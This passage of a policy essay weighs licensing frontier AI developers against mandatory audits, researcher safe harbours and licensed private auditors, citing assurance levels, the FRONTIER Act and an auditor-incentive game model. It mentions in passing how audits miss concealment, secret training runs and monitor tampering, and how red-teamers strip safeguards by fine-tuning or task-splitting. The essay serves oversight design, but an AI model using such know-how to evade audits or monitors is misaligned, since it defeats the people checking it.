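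They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and reserved licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder regulation could not control.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further in a short framework, which AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* and dates to 7 September 2023. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to get a licence from an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get the licence, they would have to run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

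Under Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, the oversight body could audit applicants itself. The framework does not mention private auditors, but it gives independent researchers a right to the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. It also suggests that state attorneys general might share enforcement. The Center for AI Policy supported the framework in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, and wanted the licensing body to check developers' information security and receive their analyses of whether a model could write malware, design bioweapons or copy itself.

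Under the first plan, outsiders' work could count towards the licence. Under the senators' plan, researchers could publish criticism, but officials made the decision. Jayapal's 2026 charter proposal takes the same approach to testing before release.

### What developers can refuse

The argument for compulsion starts with how little auditors can insist on today. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, evaluators depended on companies' goodwill and rarely got access more than a few weeks before a launch. Sometimes they had only days to work. They almost never saw training data or the inside of a model. Some developers updated a model during the evaluation, which invalidated the results so far. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the test questions, so a later model might pass the same test without being any safer.

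The contracts were usually confidential, so the public could not tell what an evaluator had been forbidden to examine or publish. Developers' reports sometimes left out the evaluators' names and methods. Most assessments measured what a model could do and barely covered security or how the company made safety decisions. They also covered a system at only one point in time, although developers change their systems often.

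An auditor with such limited access can assess the model it examined correctly and still misjudge the risks the company poses. The company may have a riskier internal version that the auditor never saw, or it may add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may still help when software splits the task into many steps. The company may also store its model weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

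Developers sometimes act on bad findings voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the United States and Britain found safety problems that companies fixed before release. But fixing a filter before launch is fairly easy. A supporter of licensing would worry more about a finding that required a six-month delay, because the developer's staff would be under commercial pressure to narrow the auditor's questions or dispute the finding.

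### Four levels of assurance

How much a licence could achieve depends on what audits can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far to trust an audit's conclusion. The cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
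| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
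| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; hardware tests; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot help much with cyberattacks and that it followed its own release rules. At AAL-1, an auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could seriously help with attacks, but it would mostly have to take the company's word about the release rules. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's tests, compare the written rules with the records of the release decision, and check that the model it tested was the one on sale. Its conclusion would then rest mainly on evidence it had gathered itself.

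An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not deliberately deceiving it. An AAL-3 auditor tests that assumption by accounting for the company's computing power, which would expose a large undisclosed training run. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company will take every chance to cheat. AAL-4 is designed for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, and it draws on the verification of arms control treaties.

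In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. One of the first examples was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The authors expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

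The upper levels support the case for licensing. A company can sign a contract that lets an auditor examine any of its decisions for several years, but can decline to renew it after an unwelcome report. An auditor backed by a licence condition would be much harder to dismiss.

### How a licence would change the bargain

A licensing authority could make an audit at a stated level a condition of approval. A developer that refused to hand over its training logs would then have no permission to release the model. If the auditor found a serious fault, the authority could withhold approval until the developer fixed it.

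A licence could also require a current audit after release. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change, for example when a developer switches off a safeguard. The developer would then have to get the new configuration checked to keep its licence.

Regular audits would also bring auditors revenue. If the roughly five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier each bought one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, the market would be worth $5 million, enough to employ about 17 specialists at $300,000 each. If each company instead needed an audit for four releases a year, the market would be worth $20 million, enough for about 67. These figures are illustrative, but frontier audits alone would probably support a small profession, and its size would depend heavily on how often the law required an audit.

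### Audits without a licence

Although Brundage and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this argument, none of their eight recommendations is to license developers. They ask instead for audits, mostly by private organisations under public oversight. They also want a body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

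Their firmest proposal for compelling developers is that governments should require audits of the frontier AI they buy. They describe this as a possible middle ground between an industry-wide mandate and inaction, but acknowledge that it would miss developers that do not sell to governments. They mention Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritised selling products, as a company that customers may have little power to influence.

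They write that a law requiring audits above some threshold would be more comprehensive, but they leave open whether the law should require audits or strongly encourage them, and which standards auditors should apply. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy and specify little about what the policy must achieve.

Supporters of private auditing prefer it partly because governments have trouble hiring specialists and keeping up with the technology. They also want to avoid concentrating control over AI oversight in one institution. A licensing authority that used private audits could address the first concern, but it would still make the final decision.

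### Which checks the government should run itself

Stein and colleagues split an audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. They compared nine American regimes and found that governments divide this work in very different ways. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only judge the auditors. Both aircraft and radio devices need official approval, so a government can keep the power to approve a product while leaving the testing to others.

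Under one proposal for AI, a public body or a government-appointed auditor would be involved in the riskiest and most sensitive checks, such as tests of model internals. Other checks would go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access to do them efficiently.

The case for public involvement in auditing is stronger when a market has a few large developers and very uncertain risks, while a large volume of audits calls for private help. Frontier AI currently fits the first description better.

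Stein and colleagues draw on nuclear safety and the life sciences to estimate roughly that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees. The June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed $100 million a year for CAISI, which would pay for 400 people at $250,000 each if none of it were spent on computing. A public body of that size would be several times larger than the private profession in the earlier example.

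### What a right of access and fines could do instead

Much of this argument supports compulsory audits without supporting a licence, because a statute can solve the access problem by itself. Anderljung and colleagues themselves describe a supervisory authority that could demand information, inspect sites, require audits and fine companies that broke the rules, without licensing anyone. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right to records, staff and systems without requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.

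A law can also create demand for audits without licensing developers. Illinois, for example, requires independent audits but does not license developers. A licence creates work for private auditors only if the licensing authority accepts or requires their reports, so the Blumenthal–Hawley framework could have produced a government inspectorate and no private auditing profession.

The case for a licence is stronger when it comes to punishing companies that refuse to cooperate with auditors. Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $300 million by launching a month before its rival. Under FRONTIER, refusing to cooperate with an auditor for that month might cost it $30 million, at the ordinary maximum of $1 million a day for one violation. The company could treat the fine as a business expense. Legislators could also deter this with much larger fines, or by letting officials halt a model,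 as FRONTIER does in emergencies. Anderljung and colleagues accept that governments can exclude people from a market without a licensing system. American securities regulators, for instance, can bar a person from serving as a director of a listed company.

Proponents reply that these penalties come after a violation, while a licence can prevent it. Prevention matters most when the damage is irreversible. If thieves copy a model's weights, no fine will get them back. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider licences for development as well as deployment, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. They point out that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

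A licence also changes what happens when an audit is inconclusive. Under FRONTIER, the government must find an imminent catastrophic risk before it can halt a model. A three-week audit that found no evidence of danger gives it no grounds to do so, even if the auditor saw very little. Under a licence, the developer has to show that its model is safe, and the authority could ask for a deeper audit before deciding. The delay would cost the developer money, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

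Whether that is an improvement depends on how much risk remains. Suppose a delay costs $500 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If a 1% chance remains after the audit that release will cause the catastrophe, the expected loss is $1 billion, and waiting is worthwhile if it would remove the risk. A 1% chance might still fall well short of the finding needed for an emergency order. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 million, so withholding approval would do more harm than good.

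Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well, and the most thorough audits are not available. A licensing authority would often have to choose between approving models on thin evidence and holding back safe ones. It would also need a standard for refusing licences, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulating too early could lock in bad rules. Their position is compatible with starting with compulsory access, audits and fines, and adding licences only for models that could do severe harm before a regulator could respond.

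## The case that central approval reduces outside scrutiny

Critics of licensing mostly agree that auditors have too little power today, but they object that central approval would weaken everyone else who finds faults in AI systems: academics, security researchers, open-source developers, rival companies, customers and reporters. They give several reasons, some of which could be right even if others are wrong.

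### A single point of failure

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan distinguish two ways of protecting society from the misuse of AI: nonproliferation, which keeps most people from obtaining dangerous capabilities, and resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm from any source. They propose resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defend it against calls for tougher government action in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

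Critics of AI nonproliferation argue that it would be harder to enforce than nuclear nonproliferation, which is at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, since the core techniques are well known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and even customers' access to capable models, which would require licensing. Society's protection would then depend on those restrictions alone. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the capability would spread to a society that had prepared no other defence.

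Their alternative comes from cybersecurity. When worms caused billions of dollars in damage online, the main response was to pay people to report bugs, build safer browsers and operating systems, and patch faster. Automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Guha and colleagues cite OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously scans hundreds of open-source programs and has found more than 30,000 issues. They argue that such projects would have been impossible if regulation had limited security research to a few organisations.

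These defenders are also outside checkers, and licensing could reduce their numbers by reducing their funding and the supply of skilled staff. A government that believes it has stopped the danger at its source has less reason to pay for bug bounties or security tests at hospitals. If this happened, public spending on such work and the number of organisations reporting AI flaws would both fall after a licensing law took effect, relative to similar countries without one.

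The evidence so far does not show that central approval reduces outside scrutiny. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, but they attribute this to the government's difficulty in legislating, funding and coordinating. The government neglected resilience without a federal licence for frontier AI in place, though a licence might make the neglect worse.

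Concentration could also make the remaining checks less useful. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) cites an earlier warning from Narayanan and Kapoor that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this monoculture might worsen security. If three models ran most of the world's AI products, an attack that worked on one could affect a large share of those products at once.

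Supporters of licensing reply that it can apply to a handful of developers without affecting small ones. With a threshold like the $5 billion of revenue in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a university laboratory or a start-up would need no permission. But such a threshold also limits what the licence can control because, as Guha and colleagues point out, small models keep catching up with larger ones. The authority would have to leave some dangerous models unlicensed or lower its threshold until it covered the outsiders it had meant to exempt.

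Supporters also return to irreversible harm, since nobody can recall a pathogen the way a software company can patch a browser after an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. This is a good argument for those measures, but a weaker one against also delaying a dangerous model.

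The two sides partly agree here. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They object more to permanent control, which they expect to tighten as models improve. They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, before court rulings and executive action rolled back the restrictions. For now, the White House disclaims any plan for permanent control. According to the Hoover Institution, its June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing forbids interpreting the order as authorising mandatory licensing.

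The resilience argument gives little support to federal preemption, because resilience requires many decision-makers to act, and states and cities run many of the schools, hospitals and utilities that need protecting. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. States could therefore keep passing those laws without contradicting the argument.

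### Fewer models that outsiders can study

In his essay, a critical review of the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that the proposal's safety standards would rule out open models even if the law never mentioned open models.

A capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If a regulator insists on a guarantee, the developer has to keep the model private and offer the public a narrow service, such as a chatbot. An open model trained in the same way on the same data could never meet that requirement, because anyone could retrain it for another purpose. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a later essay by Howard, adds that rules on releasing a model's weights would not hurt the big companies, which mostly sell access to models they keep private.

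Outside scrutiny would then fall because outsiders would have less access to information. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what researchers lose when they have to work through a company's service. If a chatbot refuses a question, they cannot tell whether the model declined, a separate filter blocked the question or the interface cut off the answer.

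Howard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have justified building powerful models by arguing that nobody can properly understand AI's risks without access to the best models. If so, independent researchers need that access too.

One sign that Howard was right would be a fall in published studies that required the weights of a near-frontier model. But such a fall could have other causes, since companies also keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, and several did so long before anyone proposed a licence. It would be better evidence if a developer that had regularly published its weights stopped when licensing began because it could not get approval for an open release.

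Supporters of licensing reply that the government can write auditors' access into the licence, but only the people named in the licence would get that access. Howard wants large numbers of people to examine the models without first being selected, because they bring expertise that a small team lacks.

Some evidence supports his view. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outside researchers found after release, including safeguards that failed in languages with little training data. An audit team of ten English speakers could easily miss that. But the same list includes ways to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further) through the company's own paid service. The researchers needed an account and the confidence to use it for this, but they did not need the weights.

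### Could a licence protect independent researchers?

Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal. A suspended researcher also loses access for other work on that company's models. Some researchers therefore delay safety studies, share findings only with close contacts or choose less sensitive subjects, such as attacks that produce text rather than offensive images. Several companies run access programmes for researchers, but applicants with contacts inside the company seem to do better.

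The paper proposes a legal safe harbour, under which the company would promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It also proposes a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Because a researcher probing for dangerous answers looks much like a criminal doing so, universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

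The paper's 23 authors include Kapoor, Narayanan and two people who also co-wrote the article by Guha and colleagues. The critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to adopt these protections voluntarily, but a licence condition could make them compulsory. Suppose a researcher tests whether a chatbot will help forge medical records, and the company closes her account. The condition might give the company a week to restore the account once her university confirmed that the test was legitimate. A company that refused would breach its licence.

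However, a licence condition binds the developer, not prosecutors or other companies that might sue the researcher. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that is a policy, and firmer protection would require a statute. Congress could also impose the same duty on developers through an ordinary law enforced by fines, without requiring a licence.

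If the licensing authority approved the universities and nonprofits that vouch for researchers, it would influence who could test models it had declared safe. It would be better to let researchers choose among several bodies that the authority does not control. The number of research accounts suspended, and the number the companies restored on appeal, would show whether the condition worked.

### An authority that cannot keep up

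Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can run most of the proposed schemes well, and warn that each could make something else worse.

| Scheme | Why it may be hard to run | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk; developers can evade them | Burdens on researchers and open projects could slow public understanding of AI |
| Licensing | Regulators must set standards for models with no fixed use, and decide which updates need new approval | Fewer competitors; industry capture; users less able to expose harms |
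| Auditing | There are few agreed standards; auditors may lack independence or access | Costs that small companies struggle to bear; audits that serve as publicity |

Licensing demands the most of officials because they have to judge each application. Car regulators can design crash tests that resemble real accidents because they know how people use cars. Developers of general-purpose models do not know all the uses in advance, so a realistic safety test is much harder to define.

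Standards also take a long time to write. American government researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and a standard on fingerprint ridges followed in 1986. The United States did not start collecting ten fingerprints at every airport and visa office until 2008. AI standards might come faster, but keeping one engineer in standards meetings can cost a company more than $300,000 a year. Large developers can afford that more easily than academics or small audit firms, so they are likely to have more say over what counts as safe.

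The authority would also be short of experts, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States go to work in government. It might come to depend on the companies it licensed for its understanding of the technology. This dependence is one route to regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the industry it regulates. The shortage of skilled staff and the authority's legal power would together reduce outside scrutiny. Officials who relied on developers' expertise could dismiss an outsider's finding because it did not fit the official test, and the company could then ignore it too.

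Guha and colleagues draw their evidence of capture from other licensed fields. One study they cite links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance of a state licensing health occupations. Another found that makers of novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. These studies concern entry and competition, so they offer little evidence on whether outsiders stopped checking. Guha and colleagues also cite research finding that licensing improved service quality in previously unregulated health occupations.

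A captured or overstretched authority might approve models faster on weaker evidence. For comparison, the FDA's median review time for drug applications was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and by 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. Researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. To show that outside scrutiny had also weakened, a critic would need cases in which outsiders reported a serious flaw and the authority disregarded it because the model had passed.

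Supporters of licensing can point to the same agency, the FDA, as proof that regulators learn. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it has begun to let manufacturers make some updates under the original approval. Those devices do narrow jobs, which makes them easier to test than a frontier model, but a frontier AI regulator might have only about five companies to supervise.

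Capture can also happen with compulsory audits, which can suit an established company as well as a licence can. Pymetrics, which sells AI hiring software, worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for the New York City law that requires bias audits of such software.

### When approval stops the questions

The last argument is that a licence creates false assurance. A judge might treat government approval as proof that the developer took reasonable care, customers might stop asking for audits, and reporters might assume that officials had already checked whether the system was safe. Outside scrutiny would fall because developers faced less risk of liability and less demand for audits, even though nobody had lost any legal right to investigate.

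The evidence that central approval reduces outside scrutiny is thin. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post, illustrates how it could happen with an invented conversation. A member of a company's safety team has found a new danger that the official tests are too old to cover, and her manager reminds her that her job is to get the model through those tests. If real companies behaved like this, outsiders would also lose the warnings that insiders pass on.

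HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised a civil rights audit that it said its product had passed. Guha and colleagues report that the company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and that people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read it. This was a private audit and involved no licence, so rejecting licences would not end false assurance. But the public would probably trust an official approval more, as investors trusted credit ratings before 2008, so a mistaken approval would mislead more people.

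Customers can also have sensible reasons to stop checking models once a regulator approves them. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and a regulator stops 70% of the flawed models and approves all the sound ones. About 3% of approved models would be flawed. A customer who would lose $10 million from a flaw faces an expected loss of $1 million with an unchecked model and about $320,000 with an approved one. If an audit that was certain to find the flaw cost $500,000, it would be worth buying before licensing began but not afterwards.

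That customer has judged the licence correctly. But ten such customers would together face an expected loss of $3.2 million, over six times the price of the audit that none of them buys. Customers who overrate the licence would check even less. If they believed the regulator caught 99% of flawed models, they would expect only about 0.1% of approved models to be flawed.

Legislators could correct the overconfidence by stating in the statute that a licence is no defence in court, and by making the authority publish what it tested and what it left out. These measures would not help customers who had judged the risk correctly but still found an audit too expensive. Those audits would happen only if the licence required them or the customers shared the cost.

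With about five licensed companies, statistics on voluntary audits would prove little. Better evidence that central approval reduces outside scrutiny would be customers removing audit clauses from their contracts after a model was approved, or judges citing a licence when they dismissed lawsuits.

### Critics who would keep the audits

Most of these critics want more auditing. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a blog post, calls a prior approval requirement "massively onerous" but supports independent auditing of frontier laboratories. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and safe harbours for safety research as policies that both sides of their debate can support. Guha and colleagues want third-party audits under a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and reporting of harmful incidents.

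Howard would move the checks from the model to its uses. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need a safety audit first. An auditor can more easily examine one connection to a chemical plant than everything a general-purpose model might do. But these checks would miss dangers that arise before anyone connects the model to anything, such as the theft of its weights.

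These positions don't settle what should happen when an audit finds problems. If the auditor can only publish its findings, the developer may release the model anyway. If the developer must wait for officials to review the audit, the critics have accepted something close to what they oppose, since Guha and colleagues themselves observe that mandatory government review of audits before deployment can function as licensing.

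## The case for licensing auditors instead of developers

A government can give audits legal force without approving any model itself. It can license auditors, require every frontier developer to hire one, and judge the auditors by their results. Supporters hope this would bind developers as a licence does, while drawing on the skill and speed of private firms. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors, the IVOs, grew out of this idea, which dates from 2019.

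### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, base their proposal of the same name on two faults in existing AI rules. The first is a technical deficit. A law may require an AI system to be fair or robust without specifying how to measure this, whereas Canada's toy rules specify how fast a flame may travel along a doll's fabric. The second is a democratic deficit, which arises because governments often leave such details to industry standards bodies. Engineers can settle how to build a safe boiler, but how much discrimination or danger to accept is a political choice.

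Under their plan, the government would make the political choices and private regulators would find the technical methods. Officials would set an outcome, either a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. They would then license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which and switch later.

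The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because each must achieve the outcome the government requires in order to keep its licence. They would also have more power than an ordinary auditor, since they could write requirements for their clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them.

Hadfield and Clark want a market because they think that AI oversight needs new tools, such as software that monitors a system continuously, and that governments are bad at inventing them. AI companies invent safety tools, but to meet goals their own managers set. A firm that sold oversight services would have a commercial reason to invest in better tools, and the threat of losing its licence would tie that work to public goals.

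### A developer and its auditor

Hadfield and Clark sketch how this could work for the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The case below adds invented companies and figures to their sketch.

The government announces that it will license testing firms and sets a deadline for developers to hire one. The required outcome is high confidence that a model will not help terrorists produce certain toxins, even under the strongest known attacks. A group of experts decides what counts as high confidence. An auditor called Birch applies and shows the group how its biologists and automated tools try to get past a model's safeguards. The experts try these methods on models with known weaknesses and grant Birch the licence.

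Alder, a developer, compares the licensed auditors and hires Birch, which is cheaper than its rivals and promises results in four weeks. Birch tests Alder's new model and obtains useful instructions for making a toxin in 14 of 200 attempts, so the model fails. Alder could hire another licensed auditor, but that auditor would have to hold the model to the same required outcome. Alder retrains the model and adds a filter, Birch finds no successful attack in a second round, and Alder releases the model.

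A year later, government testers examine a sample of models that Birch has passed. They break Alder's safeguards with a method that other auditors have known about for months. Birch has kept its prices low by reusing its old attacks. The experts require Birch to update its tests within 60 days as a condition of its licence, and they revoke the licence when Birch misses the deadline. Alder now has to hire another auditor to retest its model.

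The case depends on the government's own testers. If they had not checked, Birch would have remained the cheapest auditor and probably gained clients. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration. They accept that the government would still need money and technical staff to supervise private regulators.

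### Ball's case for private auditors

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has developed his own version. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark. He expects competing private bodies to discover new ways of governing with AI's help. He updated the argument in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball discloses that he is affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, and that when he wrote the essay he was about to join OpenAI, which such a system would regulate. He presents the proposal as his own.

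Ball prefers private auditors to a government inspectorate partly because they could pay technical experts far more than the government does and buy computing power quickly. He also expects auditing to need many new methods. An annual visit like an accountant's would reveal little about a laboratory whose AI systems are building their successors, so auditors might use AI to check it continuously.

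His other reason is that the European Union might accept the findings of a private body more readily than those of an American agency whose priorities change with the administration. That would save developers from repeating the same checks abroad. Hadfield and Clark illustrate how this could work with an example in which seven private regulators of facial recognition use three different methods. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, so the governments don't have to agree on a common standard, and a company that hires a regulator licensed in three countries can sell in all three.

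Ball would have auditors examine the whole company instead of approving individual models, because future models may change every day or differ between users. An authority that licensed models could not review each change, but an auditor working inside the company could examine how the company makes those changes.

He leaves open whether hiring an auditor should be compulsory. The government could require certification, or it could reward certified companies by protecting them in lawsuits or buying only from them. He thinks insurers and large corporate customers would avoid an uncertified laboratory even without a mandate.

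Ball calls it a legitimate criticism that these auditors would only check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, which may be weak. But he argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading laboratories are best placed to write a decent one, and that there is little time to wait for something better. After a few years inside several laboratories, auditors would know which practices work, and they or a government agency could write standards for everyone.

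Ball's proposal to let companies set the initial standard is reasonable for the first few years, but it gives up the part of Hadfield and Clark's plan that was meant to make private oversight democratic. Under their plan, the government sets the outcome before any auditor starts work. Ball's proposal includes no date or event that would require anyone to replace the companies' standard. Companies that had built their procedures around their own frameworks would have reason to resist a stricter common standard, and so might the auditors they employed. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark on this point because its IVOs would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate.

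### Fathom's voluntary version

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar division of labour. The government sets outcome-based safety standards, and licensed, expert-led organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. According to Fathom's explainer on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, these organisations also develop the technical criteria.

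Hadfield and Clark would make developers buy oversight, but Fathom's certification is voluntary. A developer would seek it to win customers' trust and gain what Fathom calls legal clarity. California's SB 813, for example, would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. A voluntary scheme is easier to pass and lets legislators test the idea at little cost. But the developers most in need of checking can stay out. A laboratory that sells nothing to the public and expects no lawsuits would gain little from a certificate.

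Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a day-long role-playing exercise with Transluce, an AI research organisation. Experts in fields including machine learning, tort law and mental health practised verifying whether AI systems write insecure code or encourage self-harm. Such an exercise can expose gaps in a procedure, but it cannot show how an auditor would behave when its income and a client's launch were at stake.

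### How to pay auditors to be careful

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models that problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing best. The players are 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators, called auditors in the 2024 journal version. The government decides how to pay the auditors but is not a player itself.

Each auditor chooses to be careful or careless. Careless work detects no unsafe companies, while careful work costs one unit more and detects 60% of them in the main example. The companies see which kind of auditor they have, then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company can always be safe, always be reckless, or be safe only when its auditor is careful.

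In one example from the paper, a reckless company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the auditor is careless, two safe companies get a payoff of 49 each and two reckless ones get 30 each, but a reckless company racing a safe one has an expected payoff of 60, and its rival loses 1. Each company therefore does better by being reckless whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were safe. A careful auditor slows any reckless company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. This lowers the payoff from being reckless against a safe rival to 44, below the 49 from being safe, and being safe also gives a higher payoff against a reckless rival.

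Careful auditors would therefore solve the problem if careful auditing were profitable. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. Under a bounty, an auditor earns 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. Under what they call vigilant incentives, an auditor receives 1.2 units by default and must return it if the government discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table gives an auditor's net payoff in the example.

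| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Default pay, careful auditor | Default pay, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good auditor deters companies from unsafe behaviour, so the auditor catches nobody and earns nothing to cover the cost of its careful work. Raising the bounty to 2 units would make careful work profitable against reckless companies, but only until those companies learned to behave safely in front of careful auditors. In the simulations, auditors stopped investing in careful work, and companies acted as if there were no auditors.

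Default pay rewards the auditor for deterrence. When companies adjust their behaviour to the auditor (bottom row), a careful auditor earns 0.2 and a careless one earns nothing. In the simulations, many auditors became careful and recklessness fell. Some recklessness remained because a careless auditor earns more than a careful one when companies are safe regardless of what the auditor does (top row). Auditors then become less careful, and some companies go back to cutting corners.

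Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government regulator that was equally good at detection. The regulator deterred recklessness more completely, but it also slowed companies down when society would have gained from their taking the risk. They therefore prefer the market when the size of the risks is unknown. But they find that over-regulation matters much less when a disaster would greatly harm people outside the company. The catastrophic risks in the FRONTIER Act fit that description, so the model gives only weak support for choosing private auditors over a government regulator there.

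Default pay also works only if the government can find out what auditors missed, so the government needs capable testers of its own. The paper's model of 50 companies copying one another's successes also poorly represents five laboratories with long-term plans. The paper acknowledges that large companies may look further ahead, and default pay still beat the bounty when the game was solved for players who do. The FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO can lose its licence over a flaw it missed follows a similar logic, though the developer being assessed would pay the IVO's fees.

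### Five clients

With fewer developers, each auditor depends more on any one client. Suppose five developers each pay $4 million a year for audits, and three licensed auditors share the work. Two auditors would have two clients each, and the third would have one. If an auditor with two clients lost one, it would lose $4 million, half its revenue and enough to pay about 13 specialists at $300,000 each. With 50 such developers, a typical auditor would have about 17 clients and lose 6% of its revenue when one left.

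Even an honest auditor would feel that pressure. Its director might hesitate to ask for a third month of testing when half the staff's jobs depend on the client's goodwill.

The small market also weakens the government's threat to revoke a licence. If the government removed an auditor that served two of the five developers, the remaining auditors might not have the staff to take them on. Officials would then have to halt those developers' work or waive the audit requirement, and they might prefer to leave a mediocre auditor in place.

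Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market, and five is not many more. They suggest capping each regulator's market share and making it easier for clients to switch. Neither helps much here, because a cap does not add clients and easier switching helps developers punish strict auditors. Licences from several countries would help an auditor only if they brought new clients, and few countries have a frontier developer.

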